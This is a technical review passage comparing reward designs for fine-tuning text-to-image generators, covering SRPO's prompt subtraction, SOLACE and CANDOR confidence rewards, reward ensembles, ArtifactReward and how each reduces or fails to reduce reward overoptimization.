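In September 2025, Shen and colleagues, most of them at Tencent's Hunyuan group, published a simpler way to use a second prompt. Their method, Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO), scores each image twice with one reward model. The first prompt includes a phrase for a style the developer wants, such as "Realistic photo", and the second includes one for a style the developer doesn't want, such as "CG Render". The reward is the first score minus the second. TextNorm's softmax would rank images by the same difference if it had only one contrasting prompt. However, TextNorm's contrasting prompts change what the picture should show, while SRPO's phrases change only the style.

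### Which part of a bias cancels

For reward models built on CLIP, such as PickScore and HPSv2.1, the score is proportional to the dot product of an image vector $f(x)$ and a prompt vector $C$, so the difference between two prompts is

$$r_1(x)-r_2(x)=f(x)^{\top}(C_1-C_2)$$

The prompt vectors stay fixed during training, so the gradient reaches the generator only through the image. If $J$ is the derivative of $f$ with respect to the pixels, then

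$$\nabla r_1=J^{\top}C_1,\qquad \nabla(r_1-r_2)=J^{\top}(C_1-C_2)$$

Anything the two prompt vectors have in common drops out of the second gradient. Suppose the prompt is "a wolf" and only three features of the image matter:

| Feature | Weight with "Realistic photo" | Weight with "CG Render" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated colour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fine fur texture | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
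| Shows a wolf | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Training on the first score alone would push the generator towards saturated colour, while training on the difference improves only the fur. But using the difference also removes the incentive to show a wolf, because both prompts mention one.

Shen and colleagues also give a weighted version, $f(x)^{\top}\big(kC_1+(1-k)C_2\big)$. With $k=3$, the weights for colour, fur and wolf become 0.5, 1.4 and 0.9. The reward again encourages the generator to draw a wolf, but the colour bias returns to its original size, although it is now smaller relative to the fur weight.

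The bias cancels completely only if it is equally strong with both phrases. If "CG Render" gave saturated colour a weight of 0.7, the difference would be −0.2, and training would make the images less saturated.

Shen and colleagues present subtraction as an alternative to mixing reward models. They argue that pairing HPSv2.1 with CLIPScore, two models whose biases partly offset each other, changes the size of each reward but not the direction in which it pushes the images. This argument is mathematically sound, because darkening an image is not the exact opposite of saturating it. Subtracting two scores from the same reward model cancels any bias that the phrases in the two prompts don't affect. However, the experimental evidence for the comparison with mixing is thin, consisting of images for one prompt, a girl riding a wolf through a dark forest.

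### The FLUX.1-dev experiment

The experiment also used a new training method, Direct-Align, which, unlike ReFL, can train on early denoising steps as well as late ones. It adds known noise to a finished image, has the generator remove a small part of the noise, and subtracts the rest exactly. This gives a clear image to score even at an early, very noisy step. Direct-Align gives late steps less weight, because training only on the last quarter of the noise levels led to more oversmoothed or oversaturated images. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) notes that Direct-Align and related methods each use one fixed combination of reward input, denoising steps and approximation, so other combinations may work better.

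In the full version of SRPO, the generator gets the reward for the wanted phrase while removing noise and the penalty for the unwanted phrase while adding noise back. The two gradients come from different noise levels, so the shared bias cancels only approximately. Plain subtraction gave slightly less realistic images, but Shen and colleagues still found it competitive.

They trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. Training with SRPO took ten minutes on 32 GPUs. Ten trained annotators and three experts evaluated images for 500 prompts, with five annotators rating the images for each prompt. The last three columns show how often images received the top rating, "excellent". DRaFT-LV is another backpropagation method.

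| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 0.678 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 0.656 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 0.636 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 0.585 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 1.223 | 0.668 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
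| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 0.665 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

Direct-Align and SRPO share most of the training method, so the jump from 3.9% to 29.4% comes mainly from the change of reward.

HPSv2.1 predicted these ratings poorly. Every method that raised the HPSv2.1 score lowered the share of images rated excellent overall, and ReFL had the highest score and the lowest share. SRPO showed no gain on HPSv2.1 but scored highest on the held-out PickScore, though only 0.01 points above Direct-Align.

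SRPO's proxy reward is the difference between two scores, so it could rise even though the HPSv2.1 score didn't change. Shen and colleagues measured this difference separately, using HPSv2.1 with "Realistic photo" and "CG Render" in front of each prompt. With SRPO, it rose from 0.463 to 0.505, and the human ratings rose too. It fell to 0.448 with Direct-Align and 0.414 with DanceGRPO. These values look too large for plain differences between HPSv2.1 scores, so they are probably rescaled.

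The ratings also favoured the quality that the phrases described. For realism, annotators marked images down for oily surfaces, oversaturated colours, unnatural highlights and overly simple textures. An image counted as excellent overall only if it was excellent on every dimension, so the untuned model's overall share could not exceed its 8.2% for realism. The rise to 29.4% is strong evidence that the images became more realistic, but weaker evidence of how much people would prefer them for other purposes.

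Shen and colleagues chose realism and texture because they thought reward models overlooked these qualities. Their choice added information from outside the reward model, which an ensemble's scores can't do. Using other phrases with the same reward model made images brighter or darker, or moved them towards the style of comics or concept art.

Shen and colleagues added words about realism and lighting to 200 photo prompts for the untuned FLUX.1-dev, but their raters still clearly preferred the SRPO model's images.

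The method depends on how well the reward model recognizes the phrase. "Painting", the most frequent style word in HPSv2's training data, gave the best results. "Cyberpunk" is much rarer, and training with it produced grid-like artifacts. Most human ratings of the model trained with "cyberpunk" were similar to those of the original model. Combining a rare term with a common one helped, so Shen and colleagues used "Renaissance-style" together with "oil painting" for Renaissance images.

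Subtraction also worked with PickScore and, to a lesser extent, with plain CLIP. An aesthetic predictor doesn't take a prompt, so Shen and colleagues instead subtracted the score of a slightly noisy copy of the image. They report less reward hacking with this version too, but the only evidence they show is example images.

### Outside tests and released models

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) independently tested SRPO's realism in *RealGen*. They gave generators prompts based on 1,000 real photographs and had GPT-5 choose the more realistic image in each pair. The SRPO model won 40.7% of its comparisons with real photographs, while FLUX.1-dev won 12.6%. Yet the SRPO model scored lower than FLUX.1-dev on both HPSv2.1 (0.297 against 0.312) and HPSv3 (12.43 against 13.58). HPSv2.1 again failed to reflect a large gain in realism, as did HPSv3, even though HPSv3's training data include real photographs.

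Ye and colleagues criticize SRPO for lacking aesthetic quality, but Shen and colleagues' annotators rated 40.5% of its images excellent for aesthetics. The criticism may rest on SRPO's lower preference scores, a kind of evidence that the SRPO paper questions. Ye and colleagues were also promoting a competing method.

Their results also raise a doubt about Shen and colleagues' comparison. When they trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 alone, its win rate against real photographs rose from 12.6% to 19.1%, and with PickScore it rose to 23.0%. Shen and colleagues' annotators, however, mostly saw realism fall after ordinary preference training. GPT-5 and the annotators may judge realism differently, or the training methods may explain the difference. There seems to be no published replication of the SRPO experiment with new human raters.

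Shen and colleagues released the SRPO version of FLUX.1-dev, and other developers have made compressed copies of it. Tencent also used SRPO in HunyuanImage 3.0, a much larger generator with 80 billion parameters. The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) places SRPO near the end of post-training, after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a variant of GRPO, and alongside another method that moves images towards high-reward examples. Tencent used it to reduce oversaturation, inconsistent lighting and poor skin texture. Professional evaluators preferred the finished model to its predecessor by 14.1 percentage points, but so much else changed between the two models that SRPO's contribution can't be determined from this comparison.

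### Confidence from the generator itself

A generator can also supply the scores for a subtraction, with no reward model at all. This idea grew out of SOLACE, a method that Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, base on a simple test. They add noise to a finished image, have the generator predict that noise with the prompt as input, and measure the mean squared error. Writing this error as $\text{MSE}(c)$ for prompt $c$, the reward at one noise level is

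$$S=-\log\big(\text{MSE}(c)+\delta\big)$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents a logarithm of zero. SOLACE averages the error over eight noise samples and $S$ over several noise levels. Kim and Cho argue that a generator trained on real, captioned images should find it easier to remove noise from images that look real and match their prompts.

An image can also be easy to denoise because there is little in it. When Kim and Cho trained on too many of the denoising steps, their generator began to produce blank or textureless images, whose added noise is trivial to predict. A KL penalty alone didn't prevent this, so they trained only on the last 60% of the steps.

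*CANDOR* (Lee et al., November 2026) showed that the same problem affects ordinary images. The researchers generated 16 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and measured each image's complexity by its compressed file size. Among images for the same prompt, SOLACE's confidence score correlated with complexity at about −0.75. They also compared pairs in which one image followed the prompt better, according to an object detector or a text reader. The better image had the higher confidence score in 48% of pairs on GenEval and 51% on text rendering, so the score was no better than chance at identifying it.

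CANDOR compares the error without the prompt, $\text{MSE}(\varnothing)$, with the error when the generator has the prompt. Leaving out the tiny constant,

$$D=\log \text{MSE}(\varnothing)-\log \text{MSE}(c)$$

If image complexity multiplies both errors by the same factor, the logarithm of that factor appears in both terms and cancels. Suppose a plain image has errors of 0.20 without the prompt and 0.19 with it, while a detailed image has errors of 0.40 and 0.34. SOLACE gives the plain image a reward of 1.66 and the detailed one 1.08. CANDOR gives them 0.05 and 0.16, because the prompt reduces the error by 5% for the plain image and by 15% for the detailed one.

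In practice, the prompt makes a much smaller difference. On a fixed set of images from the untuned model, it lowered the error by only about 2%. This explains why SOLACE's score correlated at 0.999 with a version that ignores the prompt.

CANDOR's score ranked the better image higher in 60% of pairs on GenEval and 63% on text rendering, which is clearly better than chance but still wrong in almost four pairs out of ten. Its correlation with complexity was only about 0.1. Replacing the empty prompt with a random one gave 62% and 61%, so comparing two prompts seems to matter more than what the second prompt says.

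### Training with CANDOR

Lee and colleagues then used CANDOR as the only reward for GRPO training, starting separately from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from three public versions of it already tuned on an external reward. CANDOR's reward included none of the metrics in the table, though each tuned version had previously been trained on one of them.

| Starting model | Further training | GenEval | Text | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
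|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | None | 0.69 | 0.63 | 22.37 | 0.283 | 0.91 | 3.11 |
| Untuned | SOLACE | 0.69 | 0.63 | 22.36 | 0.276 | 0.86 | 3.09 |
| Untuned | CANDOR | 0.71 | 0.70 | 22.56 | 0.297 | 1.09 | 3.20 |
| Tuned on GenEval | None | 0.94 | 0.71 | 22.53 | 0.280 | 1.12 | 3.27 |
| Tuned on GenEval | CANDOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 22.73 | 0.305 | 1.28 | 3.20 |
| Tuned on text | None | 0.70 | 0.92 | 22.45 | 0.284 | 0.99 | 3.16 |
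| Tuned on text | CANDOR | 0.74 | 0.92 | 22.55 | 0.293 | 1.13 | 3.11 |
| Tuned on PickScore | None | 0.75 | 0.73 | 23.47 | 0.321 | 1.31 | 3.41 |
| Tuned on PickScore | CANDOR | 0.74 | 0.76 | 23.55 | 0.322 | 1.36 | 3.43 |

CANDOR improved every metric when training started from the untuned model. Comparing against a score computed without a prompt resembles classifier-free guidance, which also contrasts predictions with and without the prompt, so Lee and colleagues tested whether stronger guidance would have the same effect. Stronger guidance raised the text score to at most 0.644, compared with 0.704 for CANDOR. On GenEval, CANDOR's lead over the best guidance setting was small (0.706 to 0.690).

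SOLACE did much worse in Lee and colleagues' tests than in its own paper. Kim and Cho had reported gains from 0.65 to 0.71 on GenEval and from 0.61 to 0.67 on text, and the 40 participants in their user study preferred its images for both realism and match to the prompt. Lee and colleagues found almost no change on either benchmark when they tested the same public model. They also trained a model on SOLACE's score with their own settings, and its scores fell to 0.47 on GenEval and 0.45 on text. The average file size of its GenEval images fell from 334 KiB to 213 KiB, so the generator had learned to draw simpler pictures.

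CANDOR also raised PickScore and ImageReward for all three models already tuned on external rewards, but these gains don't show that it repairs reward hacking. The model tuned on PickScore ended with an even higher PickScore, so whatever had inflated that score may have remained. The other two models scored lower than before on UnifiedReward, the only vision-language judge among the metrics. No people rated the images, and all the runs started from the same base generator.

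### Training a reward model on mismatched prompts

DeFlowCritic (Khan, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models*) uses the contrast between prompts to train the reward model, much as Su and colleagues did with pairs of captions. Khan and colleagues collected about 5,000 images from GPT-Image-1.5 and gave each one a correct prompt and four to seven altered ones. For a picture of a pink cat and yellow scissors, the target score is 1 for the correct prompt, 0.75 if one colour is changed, 0.5 if both colours are changed, and 0 if both objects are replaced. The reward model is a fine-tuned copy of the generator's network, so it can score half-finished images during denoising.

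On GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval, training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with this reward raised the composition score from 18.1 to 21.4 and HPSv3 from 6.66 to 8.07. Ordinary training on the object-detector reward reached 23.4 on composition and 7.13 on HPSv3 but took ten times as long. A fast run on the sum of the detector reward and an aesthetic reward raised the aesthetic score from 5.51 to 6.91 but lowered the composition score from 18.1 to 12.5. The same fast setup reached 22.7 on composition with the detector reward alone. This is better evidence than Shen and colleagues' single prompt that mixing rewards can improve one quality while worsening another, although other weights might have given a better balance.

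The training data pair each image with both right and wrong prompts, so they never mark one image as better looking than another. The reward model still scored some looks higher than others. When Khan and colleagues tested it on images that a vision-language judge had found to match their prompts, those from GPT-Image-1.5 averaged 0.97 and those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium averaged 0.82. The reward model is probably less confident on images unlike those in its training data. This bias was useful here, because GPT-Image-1.5's images also had higher HPSv3 scores. But a reward model trained on contrasting prompts can still be biased toward a particular look, and removing that bias would still require a subtraction or softmax at scoring time.

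### What training can still exploit

A generator can raise any of these rewards by exaggerating whatever separates the two prompts. With SRPO, an image that already looks like a photograph can score higher by looking even less like a computer rendering, perhaps through heavier film grain, harsher flash or more skin blemishes. The difference $C_1-C_2$ is also likely to be similar for every prompt, so training pushes paintings and cartoons towards photographs too. Shen and colleagues didn't see reward hacking, but their runs were short, and the realism ratings would not have penalized a cartoon for looking too real.

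The choice of phrases can also reintroduce bias. The subtraction should cancel most of the preference for attractive faces that Mannering and colleagues found in HPSv2.1. But if HPSv2.1 associates flawless faces more with "CG Render" than with "Realistic photo", the subtraction would overcorrect and make faces plainer than the user wanted.

CANDOR rewards images for which the prompt is most informative, and this may favour oversized lettering or stereotyped versions of an object. The published results may show early signs of overoptimization. GenEval was highest at the first of three reported checkpoints, at 0.715, and ended at 0.706. The text score peaked at 0.722 before falling to 0.704, while HPSv2.1 kept rising. These declines are small and could also be noise.

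Because CANDOR computes both errors with the generator it is training, the generator could cheat more directly by getting worse at predicting noise without a prompt, which would raise its reward. This did not happen in Lee and colleagues' run, where the error without a prompt fell slightly on a fixed set of test images.

Flaws related to the prompt's content are harder to remove. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) summarizes Hong and colleagues' finding that training on preference rewards tends to exaggerate style, while training on prompt-matching rewards tends to deform objects, for instance by distorting letters in ways that raise a text-recognition model's score. Exaggerated colour can raise the score for both prompts, and the increases then cancel. But a distorted letter that makes the text look more like the requested word raises the score only for the prompt that asks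 for that word, so CANDOR and TextNorm would both reward it.

Both of SRPO's prompts specify the same word, so exact subtraction removes the reward for both the distorted letter and correct spelling. A developer who uses the weighted version to restore the reward for correct spelling also restores the reward for the distortion.

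## What experiments show about the remaining gap

The error formulas predict that combining rewards removes the mistakes that differ between rewards and keeps the ones they share. Four research groups have trained the same generator on one reward and on several, then evaluated the results on something that wasn't part of the reward. Their results mostly fit the prediction, although there is less evidence than the number of published scores suggests.

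### Rewards that cover for each other

An object detector gives a full score to an image of a yellow table and a pink dog even if the image has no background. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained a generator only on GenEval's checks of objects, counts and colours, and it soon began to simplify backgrounds or leave them out. Adding HPS as a second reward brought back richer scenes and kept the requested objects, but it only reduced and delayed the problem. The shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training, so Liang and colleagues recommend stopping early.

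The evidence on backgrounds consists of example images. The published scores for joint training cover only the rewards used in training (CLIP, HPSv2.1 and the GenEval checks), and each reward rose less than when it was trained on alone. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.924 on GenEval and 0.313 on HPSv2.1 in joint training, compared with 0.976 and 0.364 in separate runs. Part of the delay may therefore come from weaker optimization of the GenEval reward.

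Wang and colleagues reported more scores for a similar pair in their Pref-GRPO experiments. They trained FLUX.1-dev with ordinary GRPO on HPSv2 alone and on the sum of HPSv2 and CLIP scores. The first three score columns measure whether images match their prompts. UniGenBench, the group's own benchmark, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
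|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 49.18 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |

Training on HPSv2 alone lowered all three benchmarks. Adding CLIP, which measures little except the match to the prompt, raised them slightly above their starting values. The biggest recovery was in UniGenBench's style score, which tests whether an image has the requested visual style. It fell from 83.9 to 75.2 with HPSv2 alone and came back to 84.9 with the pair. (A later table in the paper lists the HPSv2-only scores under the pair's name, almost certainly by mistake.)

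Wang and colleagues report that the pair's images still showed some reward hacking, again relying on examples. None of the three benchmarks measures oversaturation directly, so we can't tell how much of it CLIP removed.

Converting UnifiedReward's raw scores into win rates within each group also reduced reward hacking, without adding another reward. The example images darkened much less, and the UniGenBench score rose from 63.62 to 64.32. So part of the problem came from how training used the scores.

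Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a model that can interpret and generate images, for about 3,000 steps per run. The reward came from HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, both, or ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Training on HPS alone began to collapse soon after step 1,200, while training on HPS and Grounding DINO together gave steadier and more moderate gains.

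The benefit of combining HPS and the detector is clearest in the larger, 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. Training on either reward alone lowered the realism of its images, as rated by GPT-4o, from 0.547 to 0.475 for HPS and 0.517 for the detector, while training on both raised it slightly to 0.570. Consistency with the prompt was 0.434 before training, 0.416 with HPS, 0.445 with the detector and 0.478 with both. Training on ORM alone gave slightly higher realism than the combination, at 0.580, but lower consistency, at 0.442.

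### Averaging opposite tastes

Inpainting provides a test of rewards with different tastes. In *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), Yuan and colleagues generated 16 fills for each masked image and had nine reward models rank them. They averaged the nine ranks, took the best and worst fills as a training pair for DPO, and compared the result with pairs chosen by each reward model alone. These are GPT-4's ratings, out of 100, on two benchmarks:

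| Pairs chosen by | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| Average rank of nine | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

PickScore worked best for BrushNet, whose images are already vivid, and HPSv2 worked best for FLUX.1 Fill, whose images are plainer. The ensemble never came first but came second three times and sixth once, so its advantage is that a developer doesn't need to know in advance which reward model suits the generator.

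Six of the reward models also served as evaluators, and they ranked the ensemble much higher. It came first or second in 11 of 12 evaluations with BrushNet and in 7 of 12 with FLUX.1 Fill. But all six had helped choose the ensemble's training pairs, so none was a held-out metric.

In the 2026 extension, GPT-4 rated the brightness of BrushNet's images at 79.2 after training on HPSv2's pairs, 73.5 after training on PickScore's and 78.2 after training on the ensemble's. The ensemble's score is about four fifths of the way from PickScore's to HPSv2's, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as falling squarely between the two. For colour and composition, it is about three quarters of the way. Averaging made the results less extreme than HPSv2's but didn't cancel the biases. This would be expected if most of the nine models favour bright, vivid images, since PickScore is only one of them.

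The ensemble did best with longer training and as the team added candidates and training data, whereas GPT-4's ratings eventually fell when training used HPSv2's pairs. This is some of the better evidence that an ensemble delays reward hacking, but each reward had its own training settings, so the comparison isn't clean. On BrushNet, the learning rate for HPSv2 was ten times the ensemble's, which could have brought on the decline sooner. On FLUX.1 Fill, the ensemble had the higher rate and still did best, so a lower learning rate can't fully explain its advantage.

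The extension is also less optimistic than the original paper. Yuan and colleagues trained on the same nine reward models with CaPO's loss instead of DPO's. On FLUX.1 Fill, the plain ensemble scored higher than CaPO on eight of the nine, but GPT-4 scored it lower, at 87.6 against 88.5. They conclude that reward hacking still affects the plain ensemble.

Their own variant, CaEN, keeps CaPO's loss but counts only which image wins each comparison, ignoring the margin. It also got 88.5 from GPT-4. Counting wins, like voting, does not remove biases that the reward models share. Yuan and colleagues found that CaEN amplified these biases, and they gave more weight to CLIPScore and another general image–text model to offset them.

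Some of these differences may be noise. In another variant, Yuan and colleagues weighted each reward model by its GPT-4 rating from the first experiment. For FLUX.1 Fill, those ratings differ by at most about 2%, so the weights should rarely change which fill ranks best or worst, except by breaking ties. Yet GPT-4's rating of the results rose from 87.6 to 89.2. If such a small change can move the rating by 1.6 points, it is hard to interpret the 0.9-point gain from a new loss or the 1.4-point gain from removing VQAScore, the weakest of the nine reward models.

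### Distorted objects

Hong and colleagues found that no combination of rewards eliminated distortions in their trained models' images, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. These distortions appeared with HPS, the detector and ORM individually, and with HPS and the detector together.

To find out why, they ran a range of reward models on their 202 human-labelled pairs of clean and flawed images and checked which image each model scored higher. A tie counts as half a correct answer, so guessing would give 0.50.

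| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

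The models failed in different ways. HPS and the image-quality scorer DeQA performed close to chance. The LAION predictor and MANIQA, another quality scorer, favored the flawed image more often than chance would explain. The detector and ORM usually gave both images the same score, but when they scored the images differently, they were right about three times in four.

Hong and colleagues call this a blind spot of current rewards in general, which slightly overstates the problem, since ImageReward chose correctly more than twice as often as it chose wrongly. None of their training runs used ImageReward. We also can't tell from the published counts whether the models failed on the same pairs, which would be the most useful thing to know before combining them.

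One of their examples is a real case like the six-fingered portrait. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS scored the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290. The detector scored both 0.9, and ORM scored the clean image 0.60 and the flawed one 1.0. The flawed image scores at least as high as the clean one on every reward, so an average, a minimum, a weighted sum or a vote would all choose it.

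### A reward built to detect the flaw

ArtifactReward, which Hong and colleagues built for this purpose, is a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a carefully chosen instruction. The first version of the instruction simply asks whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure looks at images the model misclassified, writes new versions of the instruction, and keeps those that separate clean from flawed images best. It needs only about 200 labelled images and doesn't change the model's weights. If $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities that the model answers yes or no, the reward is

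$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

The 0.80 accuracy may be too high, because the paper doesn't clearly separate the images used to tune the instruction from the 202 test pairs.

For the handbag, ArtifactReward gives the clean image 0.79 and the flawed one 0.44. Adding it to HPS and the detector moves the clean image ahead, with a total of 1.92 against 1.63. If ORM is also added, the flawed image scores higher again, 2.63 against 2.52. The other rewards can therefore outweigh one that detects the flaw if its weight is too low.

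Hong and colleagues then retrained Janus-Pro with ArtifactReward added to each setting. They also tested T2I-R1, a training recipe that already mixes four rewards: HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a model that answers questions about the image. The table shows results for the smaller, 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro. GPT-4o rated realism and aesthetics, and EvalAlign, another vision-language judge, rated faithfulness to how things really look. "AR" marks the runs that added ArtifactReward.

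| Training reward | Realism | Realism, AR | Aesthetics | Aesthetics, AR | Faithfulness | Faithfulness, AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3550 | – | 0.3790 | – | 0.7642 | – |
| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.5760 | 0.6115 | 0.5470 | 0.7569 | 0.9302 |
| Detector | 0.4100 | 0.5550 | 0.4395 | 0.5065 | 0.7832 | 0.8952 |
| ORM | 0.4750 | 0.5600 | 0.5060 | 0.5095 | 0.7560 | 0.9140 |
| HPS and detector | 0.4805 | 0.5765 | 0.5960 | 0.5210 | 0.7840 | 0.8756 |
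| T2I-R1 | 0.4945 | 0.5580 | 0.5675 | 0.5195 | 0.7692 | 0.9015 |

Compared with HPS alone, adding the detector raised realism by 0.03, T2I-R1's four-reward mixture raised it by 0.04, and adding ArtifactReward raised it by 0.12. The difference is even larger for faithfulness, which hardly changed with any mixture of the older rewards. Evidently, what the added reward can detect matters more than the number of rewards.

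Adding ArtifactReward to the HPS and detector pair raised realism from 0.4805 to 0.5765 but lowered aesthetics from 0.5960 to 0.5210. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetics to less exaggerated colour. They may be right, since GPT-4o's aesthetics rating had risen most under HPS, the reward that produced the oversaturated images. If GPT-4o's ratings also favour saturated colour, part of the drop reflects the removal of oversaturation rather than worse images, but only human ratings could settle this.

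By GPT-4o's ratings, every reward improved the small model's realism, which doesn't fit well with reward hacking. The small model started from a low base, so it had much to gain from almost any reward. The larger model's realism fell under HPS or the detector alone, which fits reward hacking better.

Results on a third benchmark were also less favourable to ArtifactReward. One of its two fine-tuned judges rates perceived quality. With the HPS and detector pair, that rating rose only from 0.4482 to 0.4494 on the small model and fell from 0.4615 to 0.4558 on the large one. So the size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge, and no people rated the trained models' images.

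### Why the results differ

Consider one way in which training could change the images, such as removing the background. Let $a_k$ be the effect of a small change of this kind on reward $k$. The weighted sum then changes by

$$\sum_k w_k a_k$$

and training pushes towards the change if this total is positive, whatever people think of it.

Removing the background might raise the detector's score by 0.3, since objects are easier to find against a plain backdrop, and lower HPS by 0.4. With equal weights, the total falls by 0.1, so training keeps the background. Liang and colleagues' pair of rewards seems to work this way, as does adding CLIP to HPSv2. But if HPS falls by less and less as backgrounds become plainer, simplifying them further can raise the total, which might explain why the shortcuts came back in long runs.

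Averaging works less well for brightness in the inpainting experiments, where it only reduces the bias toward brighter images because PickScore penalizes brightness weakly, if at all. Several preference models give higher scores to attractive faces, so adding more of them doesn't help with that bias.

The detector and ORM often don't respond to a distorted racket at all, so they don't counteract the distortion. Training doesn't favour a bent racket in itself, but it can produce one if the bend comes with brighter colour or an easier-to-detect outline, because no term in the summed reward penalizes the bend. Preventing this requires an added reward that gives lower scores to images with the flaw, as ArtifactReward does.

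Combining two rewards can therefore improve backgrounds but be useless for hands, and a single effective number of models doesn't show this difference.

### Judges that resemble the rewards

The Pref-GRPO table shows that related metrics can be misleading even when they are held out of training. Training on HPSv2 alone raised PickScore, ImageReward, UnifiedReward and the aesthetic predictor's score, none of which were used in that run, but scores fell on all three benchmarks of prompt match. PickScore was also nearly the same for the two training runs, at 22.62 for HPSv2 alone and 22.61 for the pair.

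Leaving a metric out of training isn't enough to make it an independent check on the reward model if both were trained on similar images rated by similar people. The SRPO experiment also suggests this, since higher HPSv2.1 scores went with lower human ratings.

General vision-language models are more independent judges than the training rewards, but they also make mistakes. In Yuan and colleagues' test on 500 inpainting pairs, GPT-4 agreed with people 86% of the time and HPSv2 82%. That four-point difference is weak support for treating GPT-4 as the gold reward and HPSv2 as a hackable proxy. A better reason to use GPT-4 is that training never optimized against it, so its mistakes distort the comparison mainly where the reward models share them. For UniGenBench, Gemini agreed with the majority of five annotators on 83% of 400 yes-or-no checks. Those checks concern the content of images, which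 is easier to verify than whether the colours look natural.

Few studies have asked people to compare models trained on one reward with models trained on several. Thirty volunteers compared Yuan and colleagues' ensemble-trained models with other inpainting systems, and preferred the FLUX.1 Fill version to HD-Painter by 62% to 15%, but they didn't see models trained on HPSv2 or PickScore alone. The closest evidence comes from the PG-OT study, where a model trained on a single strong reward lost to PG-OT by a smaller margin than a model trained on a weighted sum that included weak rewards. This suggests that one strong reward can work better than a mixture of strong and weak ones, but people never compared those two models directly.

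Comparing runs after the same number of steps causes another problem. Using several rewards usually slows the rise of each one, and a model that has changed less has had less opportunity to hack. Liang and colleagues noticed this with the KL penalty, when runs with and without it showed similar hacking once they had reached similar rewards. They didn't publish the same comparison between runs with one reward and runs with several. Without it, readers can't tell whether an ensemble reduces hacking at a given reward level or only slows training.

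Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to the right kind of measurement in *GDRO*, though with a single reward. They trained FLUX.1-dev on the text-reading reward with Flow-GRPO, then showed participants images from two stages of that training, from the untuned model and from their own method. Participants chose Flow-GRPO's image as the best quality 17.9% of the time at a reward of 0.87 and 8.1% at a reward of 0.95. They chose the untuned model's 33.1% of the time. They called the trained versions equal in text accuracy in 82.6% of cases, so the rise in reward from 0.87 to 0.95 made little visible difference to the spelling while roughly halving the share of quality votes.

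Wang and colleagues also show the opposite error, in which the proxy underrates a good image. Their own model produced a sign that people could read easily, but the text was so slanted that the text reader scored it only 0.50. Such images can be part of a proxy–gold gap, and an evaluation that checks only for hacked images would miss them.

### The experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would train one generator with the same prompts, optimizer and number of generated images in every run, and change only the reward. Each reward would first go on a common scale. Ten runs would cover the main explanations:

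| Training reward | Purpose |
|---|---|
| PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3, each in its own run | Shows whether an ensemble beats its best member |
| PickScore with a KL penalty | Shows the effect of slower training alone |
| Mean of three PickScore copies from different random seeds | Removes errors due to the random seed |
| Mean of PickScore, HPSv2.1 and a third model built on CLIP | Changes the preference data but keeps the encoder |
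| Mean of PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 | Combines three different base networks |
| Minimum of the same three | Tests a more cautious rule |
| Mean of the same three, each normalized with contrasting prompts | Removes bonuses that don't depend on the prompt |
| Mean of the same three plus ArtifactReward | Adds information about defects |

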